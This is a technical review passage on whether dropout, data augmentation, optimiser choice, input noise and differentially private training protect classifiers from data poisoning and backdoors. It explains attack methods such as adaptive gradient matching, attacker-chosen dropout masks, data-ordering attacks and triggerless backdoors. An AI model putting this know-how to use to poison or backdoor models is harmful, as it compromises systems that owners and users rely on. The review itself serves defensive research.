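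The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. The victims with dropout also had a learning rate four times as high, batches twice as large and a slightly different training schedule, and any of these could have hidden an effect of dropout. The results table also lists a dropout rate of 0.2 among the attacker's settings. If the attacker trained the surrogates with dropout, the poisons were already optimized to work against it, and an attacker who ignored dropout might have done worse.

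The dropout was also mild. It applied to one layer of a network with at most about 100,000 weights, so the result is weak evidence about a dropout rate of 0.5 in a large network. Some of the poisons were not really clean-label. When 23 English speakers transcribed poisons from successful attacks, they gave the original label for only 87% of them, so a careful listener might have caught some of the rest.

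Despite these problems, the experiment makes it implausible that a dropout rate of 0.2 reliably stops this sort of attack. If it did, the success rate would have fallen sharply, whatever the other settings were. The victims with dropout were also slightly more accurate on clean recordings, so poor training doesn't explain their vulnerability.

### Image networks with dropout built in

Some standard image networks contain dropout, so poisoning attacks on them provide indirect evidence. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) introduced the VGG networks and used a dropout rate of 0.5 on the first two fully connected layers. In VGG-16, these two layers hold more than four fifths of the weights. In *MobileNetV2*, Sandler, Howard and colleagues (2018) designed a much smaller network for mobile devices. The version in PyTorch's model library has one dropout layer,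 with a rate of 0.2, just before the final classifier.

Geiping and colleagues trained several networks from scratch on poisoned ImageNet data, including both of these in their standard configurations. In this comparison, they altered 0.1% of the images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255. They say that standard ImageNet models are "reliably compromised". The attack succeeded on MobileNetV2, so one mild dropout layer doesn't prevent it.

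It is much harder to say whether dropout reduced the attack's success. The ResNets in the same experiments have no dropout, but comparing VGG-16 with them doesn't isolate dropout's effect, because VGG-16 also lacks their shortcut connections, has far more weights and trained with a learning rate one tenth as high. With only ten targets and one victim for each, even a fairly large difference could be due to chance.

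Gradient matching had a low success rate against VGG11 on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, mainly because the attacker's surrogates didn't include that architecture. Most of the apparent protection disappeared once they did. The VGG11 network may not have contained dropout at all, since Geiping and colleagues don't say whether it did and versions for small images often leave it out.

MetaPoison doesn't fill the gap, because Huang and colleagues didn't test dropout.

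A proper test would be simple to design. Researchers could make one set of poisons per target, train victims from scratch with dropout rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and keep every other setting the same. They could then repeat the test with poisons made on surrogates that use dropout. The main difficulty is the number of runs. If an attack normally succeeds half the time, researchers would need nearly 400 independent trials at each dropout rate to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 40%. VenoMave's comparison had 90 trials on each side, and they shared the same 30 targets.

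### Backdoors and other kinds of regularisation

Research on backdoors is sometimes relevant, although a trigger makes the attacker's task easier.

Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, studied how four regularisation methods, which reduce overfitting, affect backdoors. They did not test dropout, one of the best-known regularisation methods. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks, pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise five kinds of flower. The attacker had replaced 10% of one class with pictures of other flowers, each carrying a small black square and the wrong label, so the attack was not clean-label.

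Without regularisation, the backdoor worked on 82% of test images with the black square. The most effective method was soft nearest neighbours loss, which changes how closely images of the same class cluster inside the network. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to 51%. The rate also fell with two other methods, one that pushes different classes apart and one that keeps the network's output scores small.

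Manifold Mixup was the exception, giving the least protection of the four methods. It blends the internal features of two training images in random proportions. It was the only method that works by adding randomness inside the network, which makes it the most similar to dropout. This is only weak evidence that dropout would also give little protection, because blending two images is quite different from switching off units. The study does show that a victim can't assume all regularisation has the same effect on poisoning.

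Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor much more than any of the four methods did. In a separate test with the same flower dataset and black square, fine-tuning ResNet-50 on a smaller set of clean images cut the backdoor's success rate from 75% to 8%.

*BeniFul* (2024) reports an experiment that did use dropout, but only after training. The researchers trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-100 with three kinds of backdoor (BadNets, AdvDoor and WaNet). At test time, they randomly switched off outputs of the network's fourth block. The table shows accuracy on clean images and how often each backdoor worked:

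| Outputs switched off | Clean accuracy | BadNets | AdvDoor | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.5% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 50% | 77.6% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 80% | 65.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 90% | 55.3% | 99.6% | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| 95% | 33.4% | 94.3% | 92.5% | 90.8% |

The backdoors survived far better than the network's ability to recognise ordinary images. *BeniFul* takes this as a sign that the middle features are sparse for images with a trigger. If that means a handful of particular outputs carry the trigger's effect, it seems unlikely. With 95% of outputs off, any three given outputs are all off about 86% of the time, so a backdoor that relied on just those three would usually fail. It seems more likely that the trigger affects many outputs and that a few of them are enough to make the backdoor work.

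If dropout works by discouraging networks from relying on a few units, using it during training might have little effect on these backdoors, which don't seem to rely on a few units. The experiment can't confirm this because its networks had already learned the triggers before the researchers switched any units off, and dropout during training might have changed what they learned. A targeted attack could also be more fragile than a backdoor, since it has to change how the network classifies one ordinary image without the help of a trigger.

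*Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a defence with a "dropout mechanism" that reduced a backdoor's success to zero, but this mechanism is probably different from ordinary dropout. The defence first finds a turning point between accuracy on normal inputs and errors on inputs with the trigger, and then applies the mechanism. Ordinary dropout doesn't use such a turning point, so the result shouldn't count as evidence that switching off random units stops a backdoor.

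### When the attacker chooses the masks

Everything above assumes that the victim's software draws its masks at random. That may not be true if someone else runs the training, or if the victim has installed a tampered library.

Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, studied an attacker who can choose which units dropout switches off but can't change the data, the labels or the rest of the training code. The attacker has to drop the expected number of units and rescale the others correctly, so someone who inspected only the dropout rate and the output values would see nothing wrong.

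In a crude version of the attack on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues always dropped the first half of the images in each batch, and accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%. One likely reason is that shuffling puts different images in the first half each time, so the network still trains on all of them often enough.

When the attacker used a more selective mask that always dropped the most active units, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.5%, about as good as guessing. Yuan and colleagues explain that the most active units carry the features the network needs to tell classes apart, and dropping them keeps the associated weights from being trained. This attack depends on a high dropout rate (here 0.5), and networks recovered much of their accuracy at lower rates.

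An attacker can also target one class. In CIFAR-100, apples make up only 1% of the images, so the attacker can easily drop every unit for every apple within a dropout rate of 0.5. The trained models never recognised an apple, but their overall accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, to 59.7%.

The most subtle attack made a VGG-16 network label too many images "apple". The attacker reserved 10% of the units in the last dropout layer and kept them switched off except for a few pictures of apples, so they learned a bias towards "apple" that the rest of the network never corrected. The share of images labelled "apple" that were apples (the class's precision) fell from 81.7% to 47.1%. Overall accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 60.9% for normal training, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the attack.

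The fall in precision is measured from the average of five normal runs to the most successful of five attacked runs, so it overstates the effect of a typical attack. Using the most successful run is still reasonable for this threat, because someone who controls the training can repeat it and deliver whichever model they like. The attack was weaker on simpler data. On handwritten digits, precision for the attacker's chosen class fell only from 97.9% to 95.6%.

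These results help explain why random masks do less damage than masks chosen by an attacker. Both turn off the same number of units, but random masks affect different units and images each time, so much of their effect cancels out. An attacker can choose masks that make every training step move the model in the same direction.

Dropout can act as the trigger if the victim leaves it on after training. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attacker who trains a model to make a chosen error whenever dropout switches off particular units. The attacker then queries the model until that happens. With a dropout rate of 10% at prediction time, 100 queries were always enough, while a rate of 0.01% gave the attacker only a 20% chance. Standard software switches dropout off after training, which would prevent this attack.

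Yuan and colleagues group their work with data-ordering attacks, which exploit the shuffle instead of the dropout masks. The attacker leaves every image and label unchanged but chooses which images go into each batch, or the order of the batches. Suppose a single weight starts at zero, and each training example moves it a tenth of the way towards either $+1$ or $-1$, with 50 examples of each kind. In a random order, the weight ends near zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If the attacker puts all the $-1$ examples first, the weight ends at 0.99.

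## Does data augmentation or the choice of optimiser stop poisoning?

Random crops and flips defeat many poisons made without accounting for them, but an attacker who simulates them while making the poisons undoes most of this protection. Heavier augmentation and added noise protect better but usually reduce accuracy, and few researchers have tested them against an attacker who plans for them. The choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights) affects some attacks, but it doesn't stop gradient matching, which often works against models trained with the most common optimiser for image networks.

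### Moving the pattern

A poison works through a pattern of small changes to particular pixels. Dropout adds noise inside the network, but it leaves this pattern in place and doesn't change any unit's average output. Cropping and flipping move the pattern, which can change its average effect as well as making that effect noisier.

As an extreme case, suppose the attacker raises every second column of pixels by 8 and lowers the columns in between by 8. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel reverses this pattern. The standard CIFAR-10 crop shifts an image by up to four pixels left or right. Of the nine possible positions, five keep the stripes as they were and four reverse them, so the average change to each pixel is a ninth of its original size (ignoring the edges). Mirroring an image 32 pixels wide also reverses the stripes, so if the victim mirrors half of the images, the average change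 is zero.

Real networks tolerate small shifts better than this, because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image. A broad pattern, such as a slightly brighter patch 12 pixels wide, would also survive a small shift. So augmentation mainly threatens poisons that depend on exact positions. With 162 possible versions of each image and 40 epochs, about 78% of poisons never appear in their original position. Software that resizes images also blends neighbouring pixels, which blurs fine patterns.

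### What the benchmark changed

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary augmentation on four older attacks. They first recreated each attack in a setting close to the original, then added random crops, flips and normalisation (rescaling the pixel values). The appendix to Schwarzschild and colleagues' paper gives these success rates, each from 100 trials:

| Attack | How the victim trained on the poisons | Original setting | Augmentation, Adam | Augmentation, SGD |
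|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Fine-tuned all layers | 92% | 42% | 51% |
| Convex polytope | Last layer only | 88% | 37% | 12% |
| Clean-label backdoor | From scratch | 86% | not tested | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 69% | not tested | 11% |

Adam and SGD (stochastic gradient descent) are optimisers. The main text gives 19.09% instead of 12% for the convex polytope attack, which can't come from 100 trials. By either figure, the attack lost most of its success.

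It is less clear that moving the pixels caused these falls. The appendix describes adding augmentation to "pretraining", which for three of the four attacks happens on clean data, before poisoning. It doesn't specify whether the victims also augmented the poisoned images. Augmentation made the pretrained networks much better, and networks with better features may be harder to fool. The AlexNet variant used for feature collision went from 74% accuracy on test images to 82% with Adam and 86% with SGD.

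The hidden-trigger backdoor attack, which makes poisons whose features match those of images carrying the trigger, gives the cleanest comparison for augmentation. Its original setting already used SGD and normalisation, so only augmentation changed, and the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 11%.

The models attacked with the clean-label backdoor were trained from scratch, so they did train on augmented poisons. But the attacker put the trigger in only one corner, a placement that had already failed against crops and flips in Turner and colleagues' own tests. The fall from 86% to 1% therefore overstates the protection against an attacker who repeats the trigger in all four corners.

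### Adam or SGD?

SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient $g$. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, separately for each weight. Leaving out some small corrections, the two rules are

$$\text{SGD:}\quad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,g,\qquad\qquad \text{Adam:}\quad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\frac{\overline{g}}{\sqrt{\overline{g^2}}}.$$

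Adam moves weights with small gradients much further than SGD would. This could help a faint poison that acts mainly through those weights, but it could also disrupt a poison that relies on the gradient's direction.

The two-weight example of gradient matching shows how the choice of optimiser can change a poison's effect. The gradient of the loss for calling the bird a dog was $(3,4)$, and the altered data had a total gradient of $(2,-1)$. With SGD and a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers that loss by about 0.2. Adam's first step depends only on the signs of the gradient's components, so it uses $(1,-1)$ in place of $(2,-1)$. The inner product with $(3,4)$ is then $-1$, and the loss rises by about 0.1 at the same learning rate. With some other gradients, switching to Adam would help the attacker.

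Schwarzschild and colleagues report that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their results support this for the convex polytope attack, which succeeded 37% of the time with Adam and 12% with SGD, but not for feature collision, which succeeded 42% of the time with Adam and 51% with SGD. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for feature collision about one time in five. They also didn't test SGD without augmentation. The appendix lists only SGD-trained ResNet-18 models, so it isn't clear at which stage the convex polytope victim models used Adam.

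Both comparisons involve pretrained networks, so they provide little evidence about training from scratch. SGD is clearly not enough to protect a victim trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues trained all their own victims with SGD and momentum, and the benchmark's from-scratch victims also used SGD, yet gradient matching often worked in both tests. Neither paper tested whether those poisons would do better or worse against Adam.

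For other kinds of poisoning, the choice of optimiser can make almost no difference. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) describes an attack meant to ruin accuracy on all images. The researchers trained ResNet-18 models on the poisoned CIFAR-10 with nine combinations of optimiser and learning-rate schedule, including Adam and SGD with and without momentum. Accuracy averaged 12.2%, close to guessing, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. When they poisoned the data with random noise instead, the standard deviation was 31 points. So although the effect of some poisons depends heavily on the training settings, an attacker can choose one whose effect depends on them much less.

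The same seems to hold for backdoors. In *A Proxy Attack-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency* (2023), one trigger succeeded 92–98% of the time with SGD and 93–99% with Adam, across three types of network.

### Attackers who expect the crops

An adaptive attack is designed with the victim's defence in mind, while a fixed attack is not. This difference explains most of the disagreement about whether augmentation works.

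Geiping and colleagues tested both kinds on ResNet-18 models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with a bound of 16. Cropping and flipping images during the victims' training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%.

The researchers then changed the attack. At each of its 250 optimisation steps, the attacker shifts, crops and perhaps flips every poison at random before comparing gradients. If $T$ stands for these random changes, the objective becomes

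$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{T}\big[\mathcal{B}(\delta,\theta;T)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the same measure of misalignment as before, now computed on the transformed poisons. This favours patterns that still work after being moved. Success against victims that used crops and flips rose to 91.25%, with the same single surrogate and, according to the paper, no extra computation.

This works because the attacker can sample the same kinds of crops and flips as the victim. While making each poison, the attacker applies more random changes to it than there are possible crops and flips on CIFAR-10.

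Using eight surrogates without simulating augmentation gave 78.75%. The results table marks these victims as trained without augmentation, but this is probably a misprint, because the caption treats the ensemble as a substitute for simulating it. Using networks with different weights also seems to push the attacker towards less fragile patterns, but it takes much more computation.

Results for individual targets also varied widely around the 32.5% average. If every target had the same chance of being misclassified, the standard error across the ten cases would be about 5 points, but it was 12. Augmentation evidently protected some targets much better than others, even from an attacker who hadn't planned for it. MetaPoison's poisons were even less fragile, and three quarters of them still worked under crops and flips that the attackers hadn't simulated.

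Later studies usually give the attacker this knowledge from the start. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* draws a new random augmentation at every step of all its iterative attacks. Xu and colleagues let the attacker know the victim's whole training scheme to measure the strongest possible threat. The "undefended" victims in such papers may already use crops and flips that the attack takes into account.

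A victim could also augment the image to be classified. In the benchmark, mirroring the target image cut feature collision's success from 92% to 7% and the convex polytope attack's from 88% to 40%. Schwarzschild and colleagues used mirroring as a rough substitute for photographing the same object again. But their attackers had prepared for only one version of the target, and the victims hadn't trained on mirrored images. An adaptive attacker could treat the mirrored image as a second target, which is probably easier than attacking two unrelated images.

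### Blending and cutting up the training images

If crops and flips are too easy to predict, the victim can use heavier augmentation. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) tests several methods that engineers already use to improve accuracy. Mixup blends two random training images and their labels in the same proportions:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

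where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Cutout blacks out a random rectangle. CutMix fills the rectangle with part of another image and mixes the labels according to area. MaxUp makes several augmented copies of an image and trains on the one that the network finds hardest.

The attack used gradient matching, with a poisoning budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16, against ResNet-18 models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. All victim models, including the baseline, also used crops and flips.

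| Victim's augmentation | Success, fixed attack | Success, adaptive attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

The paper describes these as averages over 20 runs, but 20 single trials can't produce several of the percentages, so the number of trials must have varied. With about 20 trials, MaxUp's 20% is consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 44%.

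The table doesn't really support the title's claim of no trade-off with accuracy. Three of the new methods (mixup, CutMix and cutout) barely reduced accuracy, but the adaptive attack still succeeded at least 60% of the time against them. The two that protected better reduced accuracy by between 4 and 6 points.

CutMix is also a weaker defence than it looks in the table. The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, so an attacker would use the fixed one and succeed 75% of the time, which is no better for the victim than mixup's 72%. The researchers suggest that CutMix resists adaptation because the attacker can't know where the cut will fall. But the position of a random crop is also unknown to the attacker, and simulating random crops was enough to overcome that.

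Even the adaptive figures may be too low. The attackers trained their surrogate with the victim's augmentation, but the paper doesn't describe them simulating the blending or cutting while they adjusted the pixels. Simulating the augmentation at that stage is what improved the attack against crops and flips, so it might also help against MaxUp.

Mixup may work partly by making the poison fainter. Blending a poisoned image with clean ones shrinks the poison's pixel changes, on average to half their size when two images are mixed and a quarter when four are. The fixed attack's success rate fell from 90% without mixup to 45% with two images and 5% with four. This resembles the decline that He and colleagues saw each time they halved the pixel bound, though the comparison is rough because blending also adds the contents of other images.

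The ranking is different for backdoors. The researchers added a small visible patch to every training image of one class. Without heavy augmentation, the backdoor always worked, and accuracy on clean images was only 85% because the network relied on the patch to recognise that class. Mixup didn't help, since a blended image still contains the whole patch. CutMix often cuts the patch away or separates it from the rest of the image. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to 36% and raised accuracy on clean images to 94%, though these are averages over only four runs.

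### Adding noise to every image

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, observe that effective poisons are fragile. To match the target's gradient within a tight bound, the attacker has to find small regions around an image where the gradient changes sharply. A slight further change to the pixels can move the poison out of such a region.

Their defence adds two kinds of noise to each training image. The first is a fixed pattern, computed once after five epochs of training. For image $x_i$, it is

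$$\epsilon_i=\arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le 16}\ D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|\epsilon\|_2 .$$

The first term measures how much the pattern changes the network's predictions, and the second favours a larger pattern. The researchers call the resulting pattern friendly because it is as large as possible while leaving the predictions nearly the same. The second kind of noise is random and is drawn again each time the network processes the image. In the main version, it raises or lowers each pixel value by 16.

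Against ResNet-18 models trained from scratch, the defence cut gradient matching's successes from 15 of 20 attacks to none, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. With only 20 attacks, the true success rate under the defence could still be as high as about 17%. The defence did worse against other attacks and in other settings. For example, when the victims retrained only the last layer, it reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 100% to 35%, but accuracy dropped from 92% to 79%.

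The defence may not need the computed pattern. When the researchers used only random noise, drawn uniformly between −32 and 32 for each pixel value, the attack again failed every time and accuracy was 91.6%, which matches the full method within the precision of the experiment. With the computed pattern alone, the attack succeeded 10% of the time. Random noise from other distributions also stopped nearly all attacks but lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

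So a purely random change to training can stop a strong targeted attack, at least when the attackers haven't planned for it. These attackers had planned for crops and flips but not for noise.

To prepare for the noise, an attacker only has to lower the *average* misalignment over it, and a random sample can estimate an average well however many noise patterns there are. Liu and colleagues argue that preparing would be impractical because noise that raises or lowers each of $p$ pixel values has $2^p$ possible patterns, and $p$ is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. But dropout also has an enormous number of masks, and attackers average over a few of them at a time.

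A better argument for the defence is that there may be no effective poison under the noise. If poisons depend on small regions where the gradient changes sharply, averaging over large noise smooths these regions out, so even an attacker who simulated the noise perfectly would find little to exploit within the pixel bound. The noise would then change the poison's average effect on the target, which dropout may not do.

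The adaptive test by Liu and colleagues can't settle whether attackers can overcome the defence by simulating its noise. It used Sleeper Agent, the hidden-trigger backdoor by Souri and colleagues, rather than the targeted attack whose success rate the defence had reduced to zero. The ordinary Sleeper Agent attack succeeded against the defence 21.5% of the time over 24 poisoned datasets. Success rose to 31.1% when the attacker simulated the random noise, and to 30.5% when the attacker simulated both kinds of noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks fail, because the difference is within the margin of error. But if the reported margins are standard errors, the results are consistent with anything from a 15-point fall in the success rate to a rise of about 34 points.

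In another test from the same experiments, strong augmentation reduced Sleeper Agent's success only from 83% to 70%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Making the network less sensitive to its input

Instead of changing the images, the victim can penalise the network for reacting strongly to small changes in them. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, combines such a penalty with crops and flips. The victim minimises

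$$\mathcal{L}(x)+\kappa\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)\|^2,$$

where the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The paper uses a simplified model of a very wide network to explain why regularisation helps. Suppose a share $q$ of the training examples are nearly identical poisons with the attacker's label. If the poisons dominate the prediction on an image with the trigger, they shift the model's output on it by an amount proportional to

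$$\frac{q}{\lambda+k\,q},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of an ordinary penalty on the model's complexity and $k$ is a constant. With few poisons, the effect grows in proportion to their share. It reaches half its maximum at $q=\lambda/k$, so doubling $\lambda$ doubles the share that the attacker needs. The penalty on the input gradient also makes the model less able to fit its training data, but this affects clean data as well as poisons.

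Granziol tested this on deep networks trained from scratch, using a backdoor with a small L-shaped trigger. Augmentation alone did little to stop the attack. With the penalty added, the attacker had to poison a much larger share of the data. These are the results with augmentation and 2% of the data poisoned:

| Penalty $\kappa$ | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
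|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

At the strongest setting, the defence nearly stopped the attack when the victim trained for 90 epochs. But training five times as long, to recover about 4 points of accuracy, raised the attack's success rate to 71%. This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that the method produces networks "immune to data poisoning". Much of the protection seems to come from stopping before the network has fitted its training data.

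The experiments also provide little evidence about clean-label attacks, because the poisoned images had wrong labels. The network learned the attacker's association directly by fitting those labels. The published code also adds the trigger after cropping and flipping each image, so the trigger always appears in the same place. This may be why augmentation did little on its own.

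## When does randomness in training guarantee protection?

Randomness in training guarantees protection only if the victim also limits how much each training example can change the result. Differentially private training does this by capping each example's gradient and adding enough noise to hide the example's effect. But at practical settings the guarantee covers only a few altered examples, far fewer than the 500 images that attackers alter in most CIFAR-10 experiments. Private training also greatly reduces accuracy. For deep networks, nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for dropout, shuffling or random starting weights. Some methods that divide the training data among many models provide one without needing randomness.

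### The bound for a private learner

Differential privacy began as a way to protect people whose records are in a dataset. A random training procedure is private in this sense if changing one training example barely changes the probability of any outcome. Write $M(D)$ for the model that comes from training on dataset $D$, and $S$ for any set of possible models. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if

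$$P\big(M(D')\in S\big)\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(D)\in S\big)+\delta$$

for every set $S$ and every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example. The probabilities are over the random draws of training. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give a stronger guarantee. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the pixel bound $\varepsilon_\infty$.)

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, used this definition to limit poisoning. Let $S$ be the set of models that classify the attacker's bird as a dog, and suppose that $\delta=0$. The attacker alters $k$ examples. Imagine making the changes one at a time, so that $D_0$ is the clean dataset, $D_1$ has one altered example and $D_k$ has all of them. Each change multiplies the probability by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so

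$$P\big(M(D_k)\in S\big)\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}P\big(M(D_{k-1})\in S\big)\ \le\ \dots\ \le\ e^{k\varepsilon}P\big(M(D_0)\in S\big).$$

The attack's chance of success is at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ times the chance that clean training produces the same error.

Suppose clean training would call the bird a dog 1% of the time, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. With 10 poisons, the attack succeeds at most $e^{1}\times1\%\approx2.7\%$ of the time. With 50 poisons, the bound is $e^{5}\times1\%\approx148\%$, which is useless because no success rate can exceed 100%. The same argument applied to the models that don't call the bird a dog guarantees only that the attack fails at least 0.7% of the time. To guarantee a success rate below 50% against 500 poisons, the victim would need $\varepsilon$ to be about 0.008.

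Most private training of deep networks has a positive $\delta$. Ma and colleagues' result for that case adds

$$\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

to the bound. In the example with 10 poisons, this is about $16\,\delta$.

The attacker in this argument may know the clean data and everything about the training procedure except the random draws, and may change pixels and labels in any way. This makes the bound very general, but also pessimistic about clean-label attacks, because it doesn't account for the attacker changing each pixel by only 8 out of 255. The bound also depends on how often clean models already make the error the attacker wants. If they call a bird a dog 20% of the time, ten poisons could raise that to 54%.

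Ma and colleagues tested attacks on private linear models. In one test, the model predicted whether each of 310 patients had an abnormal spine, with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The attacker picked ten similar patients with abnormal spines and pushed the model towards classifying them as normal. As the theory predicts, the attacks grew stronger when the attacker altered more records, but they never reached the theoretical limit. Either the limit is looser than necessary for these learners or the attacks weren't the best possible.

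### Clipping and noise

The standard way to train a neural network privately is differentially private SGD, or DP-SGD. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient $g_i$ of each example in the batch separately and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$. It then adds random noise to the total before updating the weights:

$$\bar g_i=g_i\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\alpha}{B}\Big(\sum_{i}\bar g_i+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Big),$$

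where $B$ is the batch size and $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. The first step, clipping, is essential to the guarantee. Without it, one example could have such a large gradient that no fixed amount of noise would hide it.

Like dropout noise, this noise tends to cancel out over many steps while a poison's consistent effect adds up, so the guarantee weakens as training goes on. Training four times as long requires roughly twice as much noise for the same protection. Random batches help a little because an example can't affect a step if it isn't in the batch. The usual privacy calculation includes this effect.

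Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested clipping and noise separately. They trained models on clean data, then retrained them for 50 epochs with a single feature-collision poison, made using full knowledge of the model's weights. Clipping alone stopped many of these attacks. For a logistic regression model of shopping records, it cut the attack success rate from 47% to 9%, and adding noise barely lowered the rate further. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, clipping cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half its accuracy. Adding noise let the network keep much more of its accuracy, while the attack success rate stayed about the same.

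Clipping is much less effective against several poisons, because their clipped gradients can still add up. On the shopping records, attackers who could add more poisons succeeded over 94% of the time at every clipping limit tested, although the tightest limits raised the number of poisons they needed from about one to about five. Adding noise cut the success rate to 7%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy by three quarters, which would make the model useless.

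So in these experiments clipping, which involves no randomness, provided most of the protection against a single poison, and noise mattered against several. Many of the settings had too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so the theorem can't explain why those defences worked. A more likely reason is that the poison's gradient was unusually large. During one successful attack it averaged 7.5 times the size of a clean example's gradient, and DP-SGD reduced this ratio to 1.1. The difference is large in retraining because the model has already learned the clean data. A network trained from scratch has large gradients for all its examples at first, so clipping may single out poisons less effectively.

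The loss of accuracy may depend on the task. Rubinstein, Cohn and their co-authors (2021) report that training based on differential privacy greatly weakened or removed backdoors in text classifiers while reducing accuracy only slightly.

### Private training from scratch

Geiping and colleagues tested private training against gradient matching on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 models. The attack could alter 1% of the training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16. To push the attack's success rate below 15%, they had to add so much noise that accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points.

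Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) later got a somewhat better result using DP-SGD with $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.05$ in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*. Gradient matching succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 65% against undefended models, but accuracy fell from 92% to 76%.

The theorem doesn't explain this result either. With these settings and a clean error probability of 1%, the bound exceeds 100% at four altered images, and the attacker altered 500. DP-SGD can evidently protect a model far beyond its guarantee, at least against attackers who haven't prepared for it. The researchers reused poisons made for ordinary training, so an attacker who simulated the clipping and noise might do better, just as attackers who simulated crops and flips did.

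Multiplying by $e^{\varepsilon}$ for each altered example is also a crude way to bound the effect of many poisons. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) cites work from 2023 and 2026 that gets better guarantees for individual predictions by analysing DP-SGD more directly.

### Why ordinary randomness has no such bound

Dropout and shuffling also make training random, but they don't limit how much one example can change the model. Suppose a spam filter is a logistic regression model with one weight per word, all starting at zero, and a certain word never appears in the clean data. That word's weight stays at zero in every run, regardless of shuffling. If the attacker adds the word to one message, the weight moves in every run. A nonzero weight had probability zero and is now certain. No value of $\varepsilon$ can bound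 that change, because $e^{\varepsilon}\times0$ is still zero.

Dropout doesn't guarantee protection. Suppose a poisoned message introduces a new word, and dropout removes each word in the message half the time. The new word's weight stays at zero only if dropout removes the word every time the message comes up, and the chance of that over 40 epochs is about one in a trillion. Random starting weights would hide a small shift in that weight, but ordinary training doesn't limit the size of the shift.

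The spam filter example shows that no guarantee holds for every dataset. Ordinary randomness can still stop some attacks, as random crops did with many fixed poisons.

For some simple learners, dropout provides privacy. *To Drop or Not to Drop* (Jain, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015) studies a procedure in which each record marks some of the options on a list, and the option with the fewest marks is chosen. Dropout erases each mark with probability one half before the count. If an option has 400 marks, about 200 survive, with a standard deviation of 10. Changing one record changes the count by at most one, so the noise hides that change well.

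This works only if every option has enough marks. An option with no marks has a count of zero in every run, so adding a single mark would change the count in half the runs, much like the new word in the spam filter. The procedure therefore starts with a noisy check on the data and gives no answer if any option might have too few marks. Jain and colleagues prove that the procedure with this check is differentially private. They extend the method to generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression, where it also requires a condition on the data.

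The proof doesn't carry over to deep networks, whose loss functions aren't convex. In the counting example, dropout also erases marks only once, whereas a neural network gets a new mask every time it processes an image. Averaging the count over 40 separate masks would shrink the standard deviation from 10 to about 1.6 and remove much of the protection.

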